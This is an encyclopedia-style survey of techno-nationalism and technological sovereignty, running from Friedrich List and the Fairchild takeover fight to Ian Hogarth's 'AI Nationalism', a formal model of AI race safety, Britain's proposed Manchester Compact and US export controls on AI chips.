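# Techno-nationalism, technological sovereignty and sovereign AI

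## Where the ideas of techno-nationalism and technological sovereignty come from

An artificial intelligence (AI) service such as a chatbot depends on a series of layers called the AI stack. From bottom to top, the layers are minerals and energy, chips, the data centers that house the chips, training data, trained models, and applications. Chips and data centers supply compute, the processing power needed to train and run a model. Hardly any country has all of these layers. American firms design most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can cut others off.

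Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and prosperity depend on technology that it makes or controls at home. The word also covers policies based on this view, such as subsidies for domestic firms, tariffs, limits on foreign takeovers, and export controls, which require a government license to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Techno-globalism is the opposing view that technology develops and spreads across borders, so nations gain more from openness than from self-reliance.

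Technological sovereignty is a state's ability to obtain and govern critical technology without depending on one foreign supplier or government. It requires less than self-sufficiency, or autarky. A country that makes no chips, but can buy them from firms in three friendly countries and sets its own rules for their use, has a good deal of technological sovereignty. A country has less than it appears to if its only chip factory would stop without one foreign company's machines. Christoph March and Ina Schieferdecker make this distinction in the title of their 2023 article, *Technological Sovereignty as Ability, Not Autarky*. Concern about dependence on foreign technology goes back at least to 1964, when Pierre Cognard, an official at the French government's research agency, wrote that it would be absurd to turn away every foreign firm with superior technology, but doubted that a nation could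 stay politically independent if such firms moved in everywhere.

A state can act on that worry through managed interdependence, reducing its risks through several suppliers, alliances and common standards instead of trying to own every layer. "Sovereign AI" is a newer label for AI infrastructure, models or data that a state controls to some degree, though governments and vendors disagree about how much control the term implies.

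### List and the developmental state

The economic case for techno-nationalism is much older than the word. The German economist Friedrich List set it out in *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), when British factories could undersell almost anyone. List distinguished wealth from the power to produce it. He argued that people become richer or poorer depending on whether they can produce more than they consume, and thought the same held for nations. Cheap imports benefit a country at first, but if they prevent it from opening its own factories, its people do not acquire the skills on which later income depends. List therefore thought the country should accept more expensive goods for a while. He wrote that the nation "must sacrifice some present advantages in order to insure to itself future ones" (quoted in the American foundation Liberty Fund's portrait of List). Alexander Hamilton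 had made a similar case for American tariffs in 1791. Economists call temporary support for a young domestic industry until it can compete with foreign firms infant-industry protection.

The business scholars Lynn and Salzman (2022), in *Technology Globalization and Techno-nationalism*, credit List with much of the thinking behind German and Japanese policy in the late nineteenth century. They also object that List and his followers treated technology as a zero-sum game, in which one country's advance is another's loss. That objection is partly fair, but in his *National System* List also described a universal association of nations as the eventual goal, provided its members first reached a similar level of culture and power. He feared an association run by a single dominant nation, with all the others dependent on it, and advocates of technological sovereignty have much the same fear.

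In the twentieth century Japan put a version of List's argument into practice. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson described this in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), a history of the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. After the Second World War the ministry's officials picked industries they expected to matter later, held back competing imports, steered cheap credit to domestic firms, and used their control of foreign currency to decide who could license foreign technology and on what terms. The firms stayed in private hands and competed with one another. Johnson called such a state "developmental", unlike the American state, which mainly sets rules for markets and leaves the choice of industries to them. *Economic nationalism* (Levi-Faur, 2001) presents the success of Japan and its neighbors as a reason for scholars to take List's tradition seriously again after decades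 of neglect.

South Korea and Singapore followed a similar course, and *Science and Technology in a Global Commons* (Lynn and Salzman, 2023) counts the United States and Germany as earlier cases. These countries restricted imports and subsidized domestic firms until the firms could compete abroad. But they also sought out as much foreign technology and knowledge as they could get, and worried little about other people's patents while they were catching up. The record of developmental states is therefore poor evidence for shutting out foreign technology.

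Protection does not always work. Lynn and Salzman find that it sometimes let young firms in emerging economies mature, but in rich economies it often only delayed the decline of old firms and slowed the arrival of new technology. Their example is American steel companies, some of which cared more about guarding the home market than about investing in better methods.

### Two tests for infant-industry protection

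Economists have two classic tests for whether temporary protection of an industry is justified. In 1848, John Stuart Mill allowed that it could be if the industry suited the country and would eventually survive without help. Later in the century, the Irish economist Charles Bastable added the harder condition that the later gains, discounted to their present value, must exceed the cost of the support.

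Discounting matters because the costs come before the gains. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 100 received a year from now is worth about 95 today, and 100 received in ten years about 61. In an invented example, a government supports a new industry at a cost of 100 a year for five years, which has a present value of about 433. From year 6 the industry needs no more help and brings the country gains of 60 a year. Whether the industry passes Bastable's test depends on how long those gains last.

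| Years of gains, from year 6 | Present value of gains | Gains minus cost (433) | Bastable's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 204 | −229 | fails |
| 10 | 363 | −70 | fails |
| 13 | 442 | +9 | passes |
| 15 | 488 | +55 | passes |

The ten-year case is the misleading one. The investment loses money after discounting, even though the industry meets Mill's condition by surviving without support for a decade, and the country gets back 600 before discounting for an outlay of 500.

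If a technology ages quickly and becomes obsolete five years after support ends, the gains have to reach about 128 a year to break even, more than twice the figure in the example. A government that pays for a particular chip or AI model should expect this problem. It has a better case if the money builds something that outlasts the product, such as engineers who can design the next one, which is List's distinction between wealth and productive power. But the claim that skills will carry over needs separate evidence, since almost any failed project leaves some trained people behind.

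Mill's and Bastable's tests count only economic gains, but governments sometimes pay for protection against losing foreign supplies. In *Nations*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton (2008) describes how Nazi Germany made petrol from coal to stop relying on imported oil. Production reached 3 million tons in 1944. South Africa under apartheid later built an industry twice the size, using a related process, and expanded it after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The petrol never competed on world markets, so these projects failed as infant industries, but they kept the German air force flying and helped apartheid South Africa withstand the loss of its suppliers. Whether such protection is worth paying for depends on how likely a cutoff is, how much damage it would do, and whether stockpiles or a second supplier would cost less.

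### Reich, Japan and the Fairchild bid

The term "techno-nationalism" came into common use through an American argument about Japan. In the 1970s and 1980s, Japanese chip makers took a large part of the world market from American ones. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the American share of sales by merchant producers (firms that sell their chips to others) fell from 60 percent in 1975 to under 50 percent in 1985, while the Japanese share rose from 20 to 40 percent. The shift was much larger in memory chips. American firms accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost, and in 1986 the two governments signed an agreement meant to stop this.

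Robert Reich, then teaching at Harvard and later US Labor Secretary, published "The Rise of Techno-Nationalism" in *The Atlantic* in 1987. *The Lure of Economic Nationalism*, a recent book, describes the article as important to the modern use of the term. Reich used the term to criticize a growing belief in Washington that American inventions were national property, which the government should keep foreigners, above all the Japanese, from exploiting. He argued that American laboratories were inventing plenty, but American companies and workers were too slow to turn the inventions into good products, and that restricting access to the research would not fix this.

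According to *Join us in preparing people for tomorrow's jobs* (Vinsel, 2025), Reich argued in the early 1980s for industrial policy, including subsidies and trade protection for American companies that were falling behind. By the end of the decade, he instead wanted public money spent on workers' skills, which stay in the country whoever owns the factory. *The Perils Of Techno-Globalism*, a 1990s essay hostile to techno-globalism, names Reich among the writers who did most to strengthen the globalist side.

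The best-known case from the dispute began in October 1986, when the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu announced that it would buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor for about $200 million. One of Fairchild's engineers had developed the first practical integrated circuit, and in 1966 the company was the largest chip maker in the world. Twenty years later it was losing money, and its chief executive had asked Fujitsu to rescue it. The Los Angeles Times reconstructed the resulting fight inside the Reagan administration in *The Fairchild Deal* (1987). Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and other "techno-hawks" wanted to stop the sale. The Treasury, the State Department and nearly all the administration's economists wanted to let it proceed, since official policy welcomed foreign investment.

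The hawks had two arguments of very different quality. Michael Smith, the deputy trade representative, told colleagues: "We can't be a world power if we don't make our own semiconductors." This is List's argument, and it gives no particular reason to save Fairchild, which had fallen well behind other American firms. The second argument was that the sale would make Cray Research, whose supercomputers the National Security Agency used, dependent on Fujitsu. Cray bought an essential type of fast chip from Fairchild and Fujitsu. After the sale, Fujitsu would control both sources, and since it also made supercomputers, it might keep the best chips for itself. This is a worry about technological sovereignty in the strict sense, and a binding supply contract or a new second source might have addressed it without a ban.

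Other facts weakened the security case. Defense contractors accounted for 35 to 45 percent of Fairchild's sales, but none of them relied on it alone for technology, and Fairchild was not directly involved in classified work. It was also already foreign-owned. Schlumberger, a French-controlled oil services firm, had bought it at the end of the 1970s with far less outcry.

The government had no strong legal ground for blocking the deal, but Schlumberger and Fujitsu abandoned it in March 1987, days after Baldrige attacked the sale in front of reporters. Schlumberger blamed "rising political controversy", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled* (1987). National Semiconductor, an American competitor, then bought Fairchild for about half of what Fujitsu had offered. The intervention kept Fairchild in American hands, and National Semiconductor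 was the clearest beneficiary. The intervention also influenced the Exon-Florio provision of 1988, which, as White House press secretary Fitzwater later summarized it, gave the President power to block a foreign takeover on credible evidence that the buyer might act against national security.

### Techno-globalism, and the objection to both

By the mid-1990s, economists were calling the other side of the argument techno-globalism. In *Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*, Sylvia Ostry and Richard Nelson (1995) described two conflicting trends. Governments increasingly believed that long-term wealth came from superior technical skill, so they backed the firms and industries that seemed likely to succeed. Meanwhile, technology was spreading faster, which gave inventors less time before competitors caught up. To recover the high cost of research in that shorter time, firms had to sell and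 invest worldwide. National support for a firm is therefore worthwhile only if other countries keep their markets open, but such support gives those countries a reason to close them. Ostry and Nelson warned that trade and subsidy wars could follow.

Edgerton (2007), in *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*, calls techno-nationalism and techno-globalism ideologies, as distinct from actual policies or facts, and doubts that either describes the world. The 2008 chapter supplies the evidence. Nearly every country gets more of its new technology from abroad than it creates, and national growth rates do not rise with national spending on research. These findings contradict the techno-nationalist assumption that a country uses what it invents and grows according to how much it invents. Italy overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research.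 Spain was among the fastest-growing economies in Europe in the 1980s and 1990s with research spending below 1 percent of GDP. The Soviet Union in the late 1960s devoted 2.9 percent of its national product to research, the same share as the United States, but gained little new industry from it.

Edgerton also finds a flaw in the usual economic argument for public research, which is that the state should pay because private firms will underinvest if others can copy their results. Other countries can copy the results of public research too, so the argument strictly holds only for a closed economy, or for one as dominant as the United States was in the 1950s, where the argument originated.

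Edgerton is equally critical of techno-globalism. Henry Ford predicted in the 1920s that the airplane and the radio would bind the world together, but in the following decade trade shrank and governments used both inventions to build up national power. States also had a large influence on which technologies existed at all. Between the wars, about three-quarters of the output of the main aircraft industries went to armed forces, and the internet began with American military funding.

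The growth figures come from countries that could borrow technology, so they show little about a country whose suppliers refuse. Italy could do without inventing much because foreign firms were willing to sell it machines and licenses. Edgerton's history suggests, though, that refusal is hard to keep up. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all flying the same American bomber, despite the Cold War, because the Soviet Union had copied B-29s that came down on its territory. Lynn and Salzman note that Britain banned the export of certain machines and the emigration of skilled artisans during the Industrial Revolution, but delayed the spread of its methods by only a few years. Still, a few years can matter a great deal when the technology is changing fast or a war is near, so how long a delay lasts is at least as important as whether the technology eventually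 gets out.

### The recent form

Since about 2018, security motives have grown in importance relative to economic ones. *Managing technological sovereignty*, a review of research on semiconductor policy, finds that studies from this period overwhelmingly treat techno-nationalism as the main driver of national chip strategies, and that governments now value the industry more for security than for efficiency. The think tank New America describes American techno-nationalism as a foreign policy framework centered on competition with China. China has its own doctrine of self-reliance, and the European Union is trying to depend less on American cloud and AI companies.

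Yadong Luo, who studies international management at the University of Miami, has given the most widely used account of the change. *Open Innovation versus Techno-Nationalism*, by Reinert, quotes his definition of "new techno-nationalism" as a kind of "systemic competition thinking". The older form was mostly about catching up or staying ahead in industry, and a government could judge it by sales, jobs and growth. In the newer form, a government also treats the exchange of technology across borders as a matter of national security and sees its rival as a different political system as well as a competitor. A supplier's nationality then matters more than its price, because officials consider how the supplier's government might use their country's dependence on it. The University of Miami's *Techno-nationalism trend fuels global disorder* (2024) reports that Luo sees the results as aggressive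 protectionism, less cooperation through international bodies and more volatility for business. The change also makes the policies harder to check, because a government can still defend a subsidy that fails Bastable's test by claiming that it protects the country, and there is no agreed way to put a monetary value on that protection.

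## Ian Hogarth's "AI Nationalism" and the argument about an AI race

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that progress in AI would lead to a new kind of geopolitics, in which states back and protect domestic AI firms and compete through them. This form of techno-nationalism takes its name from the essay.

Hogarth predicts that machine learning (training software on data, the basis of modern AI) will keep advancing and spread to every industry. He expects it to create huge companies, destroy millions of jobs, give armed forces new weapons, and eventually speed up science, so that one country might, for example, be the first to build a working fusion reactor. These changes will be too large for governments to ignore, so they will fund and protect their own AI firms. This will lead to an arms race, by which Hogarth mostly means a competition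 where a country's gains depend on its strength relative to others. The race will bring in more money, which will speed up AI progress and lead to the earlier arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work.

Two steps in this argument need more support than the others. First, instability gives governments a reason to act, but not necessarily to act alone. Hogarth acknowledged that investment between the United States and China was growing, with American-backed deals with Chinese startups rising from 5 in 2016 to 20 in 2017, but he expected the economic and military stakes to outweigh such ties. Second, the claim that a race would speed up AI depends on how much states would spend. Hogarth noted that the Manhattan Project grew from nothing to more than 100,000 employees within three years, and thought a similar effort could raise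 investment in AI to between 10 and 100 times its 2018 level.

### What states can do, and what Hogarth wanted

The essay lists nine actions open to a government, roughly from the most to the least common over the previous decade:

1. Fund machine learning research.
2. Shape standards and regulations to suit domestic firms.
3. Subsidize venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a major customer of domestic firms.
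6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalize them.

Hogarth expected states to take the actions toward the end of the list much more often within a few years. There were already signs of this in 2018, when France began requiring government approval for foreign takeovers of AI companies. But all nine actions concern a state's own firms. The list omits export controls, which deny a rival the inputs it needs, although Hogarth identified semiconductors as arguably the weakest part of China's AI strategy.

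Hogarth's main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought for £400 million in 2014, before its Go-playing program AlphaGo made it famous. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it should still try to reverse it. The case differs from the Fairchild affair of 1987, in which American officials fought for a company in decline. But by Hogarth's figures, DeepMind had no revenue and would have needed close to half a billion dollars to stay independent between 2014 and 2018, more than half of the £600 million that the British government promised for its entire AI plan in 2018. If Britain had blocked the sale without replacing Google's money, DeepMind might have stayed independent but lost much of its research.

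Hogarth repeated a warning about countries without large AI companies from Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist who once ran Google China. Lee argued that if American and Chinese companies earn most of the profits from automation and pay most of their tax at home, other governments cannot tax those profits to support workers who lose their jobs. They would then have to bargain with whichever country supplies their AI, accepting welfare subsidies in return for letting its companies keep profiting from their citizens. Hogarth compared this dependence to a new kind of colonialism.

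Hogarth called the nationalism he predicted a dangerous path. In the long run he wanted AI to become a global public good, like GPS, under a non-profit organization that would be a cross between Wikipedia and the United Nations. He thought it naive to expect this soon, so in the meantime he favored "AI patriotism" for smaller countries, following George Orwell's distinction between patriotism, which is defensive, and nationalism, which seeks power over others. With strong AI companies, he reasoned, Britain would have a say in negotiating global rules. But a subsidy or a blocked takeover looks much the same to other governments whether the motive is defensive or not, so patriotism in several countries at once could still produce the race that Hogarth feared.

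### Reception

The first readers mostly agreed with him. The investor Matt Clifford called the essay superb in his weekly newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, and took up the idea of "AI client states", countries that must align with an AI superpower. Clifford was less hopeful than Hogarth about cooperation, which Hogarth had modelled on the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Spence (2019) judged in *The birth of AI nationalism*, published in the *New Statesman*, that Hogarth had not exaggerated, and pointed to the AI strategies of Canada, France and India. A national strategy is weak evidence, though, since it may contain nothing stronger than research funding.

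Later critics objected to the idea of a race. In a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of the technology industry, the Cambridge researcher Kerry McInerney argued that talk of a US-China arms race draws on old racist fears of Asia as a threat to Western civilization. It turns a policy dispute that governments could settle into an unresolvable clash of civilizations. McInerney declined to defend the Chinese state's use of AI. The argument helps explain why talk of an arms race persuades people, but a real military rivalry could exist alongside the prejudice.

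The AI Now Institute's essay collection *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) objects on economic grounds that public money for "national" AI tends to go to a few mostly American companies, because they own the cloud services and chips. The editors also ask why AI should come before other uses of the money, such as school lunches.

Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, compares AI nationalism to the trade policies of the 1930s. The economist Joan Robinson used "beggar-thy-neighbor" in that decade for policies that benefit one nation at the expense of the rest, such as tariffs meant to save jobs at home. Aaronson calls the United States an extreme case because it has limited China's access to chips, personal data and capital. The comparison is imperfect because a tariff harms the neighbor as a side effect, while an export control is meant to hold the rival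 back. Evidence that the controls harm China therefore doesn't show that they have failed. Aaronson's evidence of harm at home is a stronger argument against them. It includes a World Bank study which found that US export controls reduced innovation in both countries, although Aaronson concludes that the research on innovation is inconclusive overall.

### How the predictions have fared

| Hogarth's prediction | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
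|---|---|---|
| The US and China race, and states back domestic AI firms | Both have happened | Borne out |
| AI becomes the most important area of government policy | A leading concern, but one of several | Partly |
| Blocking takeovers and investment, and even nationalization, become more common | More screening and more limits on investment, but no nationalization of a leading AI developer | Partly |
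| Investment in AI could grow 10 to 100 times as states join in | Enormous growth, mostly from companies | Partly |
| Countries without AI giants risk becoming economic dependents | Heavy reliance on foreign suppliers, but no bargain of the kind Lee described | Partly |
| Smaller states could afford to compete on compute | Companies now spend more than most states can | Wrong |
| US antitrust action against Google and Amazon will not come | The US government sued both | Wrong |

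The growth of takeover screening is clearest in Britain, where the National Security and Investment Act of 2021 requires buyers to notify the government of many acquisitions in specified sensitive sectors, including AI. The United States went beyond Hogarth's list in October 2024, when the Treasury restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. Aaronson says this went further than any other nation had gone. She also finds that most countries have not adopted AI nationalist policies, and that those that have tend to be rich and already strong in AI.

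Hogarth thought that Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory compete head to head with the two giants, because the leading companies' computing costs were hundreds of millions of dollars, a small sum beside a government budget. That was reasonable when he wrote it. As an extreme case, he imagined Britain spending something like its annual defense budget, then £45 billion (about $60 billion), on AI. In January 2025 Microsoft said it expected to spend more than that, about $80 billion, on AI data centers in a single financial year.

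British public spending is much smaller. The AI Now Institute put the government's compute investments at close to $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's pledge for cloud infrastructure in Britain at nearly double that. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that British technology executives asked for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI in September 2026, which is well under half of Microsoft's figure for one year. A few very rich states and the European Union can announce larger sums, but even they would have to buy much of the equipment abroad. An article from the Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge, points out that all the equipment in a national digital infrastructure requires traded components, many of which have only a few makers.

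Hogarth's antitrust prediction failed sooner. He expected Washington to spare its technology giants, at least for the time being, because it needed them to compete with China. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and over advertising technology in January 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023. Judges ruled against Google in the search case in 2024 and the advertising case in 2025. In September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. That reason concerns competition within the American market, so it gives little support to Hogarth's theory about China.

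Hogarth put US government spending on unclassified AI research at $1.2 billion in 2016, and Aaronson gives an estimate of $3.1 billion for 2024. The two figures may not cover the same programs, but the increase is far less than tenfold. Private companies supplied most of the acceleration that Hogarth expected from states. The historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

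### Does a race make AI less safe?

The standard model of the danger of an AI race is older than Hogarth's essay. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety work slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

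A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises.

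Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake if the leader's safety is at or below *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*. When the two teams are close in capability, *Δ* is small and the leader takes almost no precautions.

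With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The paper's surprising result is that, in its model, the risk is never higher when no team knows any team's capabilities than when teams have some of this knowledge. Once they have some, openness between rivals can still reduce the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is lower when both teams know all the capabilities than when each knows only its own.

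The model makes many simplifying assumptions, including that there is a single race with a single winner and that safety work never makes a product better or easier to sell. It shows how competition could reduce safety, but its percentages are not forecasts.

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warn that talking about a race, as well as running one, can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and can raise the risk of conflict. The model suggests that rhetoric alone could do this by increasing enmity or by convincing a leader that its rival is closer than it is. A leader that believes this will take fewer precautions even if the belief is false.

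Supporters of a national lead reply that a country far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that export controls could help democracies build a lead and then use part of it to learn how AI systems work internally. This holds up to a point in the race model, because the leader's safety level, *Δ*/*e*, rises with its lead. But measures that widen the lead may also increase enmity. A leader ahead by 0.3 with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If controls raise the lead to 0.45 and enmity to 0.9, the safety level falls to 0.5.

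Another problem with the reply is that *Δ* is the gap between the two leading teams, and both may be in the same country. An American lead over China gives an American company little room to slow down if another American company is just behind it. The leading companies would have to agree to use the lead to slow down, or their government would have to make them.

Events in 2026 give little sign of this. President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted this position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. In October, Trump turned down calls for joint safety work but announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper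 innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's call is not strong evidence of restraint, since a country that is behind gains if the country ahead slows down. Trump's position does not prove that rivalry is the cause either, because a government may oppose regulation for purely domestic reasons.

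Rivalry has not ruled out talks between the United States and China. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported before Trump and Xi met in September that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of their agenda. It is less clear what such talks could produce. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

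### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an agreement that would test Hogarth's hope for smaller states. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for the agreement. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

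Britain is pursuing sovereignty at the same time. A month earlier, HM Treasury had announced a package that included help for home-grown AI firms to expand, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Some in the industry want much more. Woollacott (2026) reported a trade body's call for a unified national plan in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*. The language was close to Lee's warning about economic dependence.

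The published guardrails are compatible with both aims, because none of them would stop a country from subsidizing its firms or building data centers. They also would not cap the speed of development, which limits what the Compact could do about a race. Its disclosure rules would matter more if they let each developer see that its rivals were taking safety precautions too. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but their results also give a reason to treat incident reports differently from information about the capabilities of a rival's next model.

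Britain's influence in these negotiations comes partly from the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and whose expertise Burnham is now offering to other countries. Hogarth did not foresee this asset in 2018, though he later chaired the government taskforce that became the institute. A state can therefore gain influence without owning a leading AI company, but that influence may be weak. In the AI Now Institute's collection, Matt Davies warned that the AI Security Institute could end up providing voluntary services to large incumbent companies. Burnham also had to ask the chair of DeepMind, which Google owns, what the laboratory was seeing in its research.

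The institute has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. The United States, which hosts that meeting, plans to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Burnham's summit in Manchester is in November 2027, leaving less than a year after the G20 meeting to change the American position or find a form of independent checking that needs no new international body.

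## US chip export controls and China's drive for self-reliance

Export controls, which Hogarth's list omitted, have become the main American measure against China's AI industry. The best-known theory of how such measures work comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Networks of trade and finance tend to form hubs because companies save money by using the bank, exchange or supplier that most others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

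Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

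Under Farrell and Newman's theory, a government can exploit a network only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. Washington could tap internet traffic, for instance, but had no agency able to shut other countries out of the network. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to cooperate. Where there is no hub, as in the oil market with its many sellers, governments can't use the network to monitor others or shut them out. Farrell and Newman also predicted that states under such pressure would try to leave the network or use hubs of their own.

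### The AI chip supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated each step of the chain is. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

| Step | Leading supplier | Share | Index | Home of the leader |
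|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | 86% | not available | United States |
| Chip-design software | three firms | 74% together | 2,030 | mainly United States |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC | about 90% | not available | Taiwan |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | 57% | 4,174 | South Korea |
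| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 | Taiwan |

Lithography machines print the circuits, and packaging joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips beside it that feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make all of the high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the three as effectively sold out, with customers reportedly offering to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. TSMC's share of fabrication comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints*. Nvidia depends on these companies as much as its customers depend on it. Its 2026 filing names TSMC and Samsung as its foundries, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

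The US government has direct authority over the leading firms in only the first two rows. It reaches much of the rest through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC. The factory uses American machines, so TSMC needs a US license to deliver the chip, even though no American company takes part in the sale. Washington used a version of this rule against Huawei in 2020. In 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries to its export restriction list, and foundries then needed a license to send them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department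 agency that runs export controls, extended this approach to chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*.

Washington has also relied on the Dutch government, which has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. According to the theory, this kind of cooperation is necessary when hubs are in several countries.

The panopticon effect is much weaker for chips than for bank messages. SWIFT has a record of each payment, but a chip can change hands after its first sale without passing through a hub again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after the sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls give officials no means of doing these things.

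### From October 2022 to the H200

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the first broad controls on AI chips to October 7, 2022. These controls used a measure now called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Without multiplying by bit length, a chip could appear more powerful just because it worked with shorter, less precise numbers.

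The 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the data transfer rate and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that these were nearly the same chips as the restricted ones and that a 2023 rule banned them too. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400, to fit under the new limits.

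In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into tiers, with few limits on chip exports to close allies, caps on those to most other countries, and a near-total ban on those to China and other arms-embargoed states. It also controlled the export of some advanced models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

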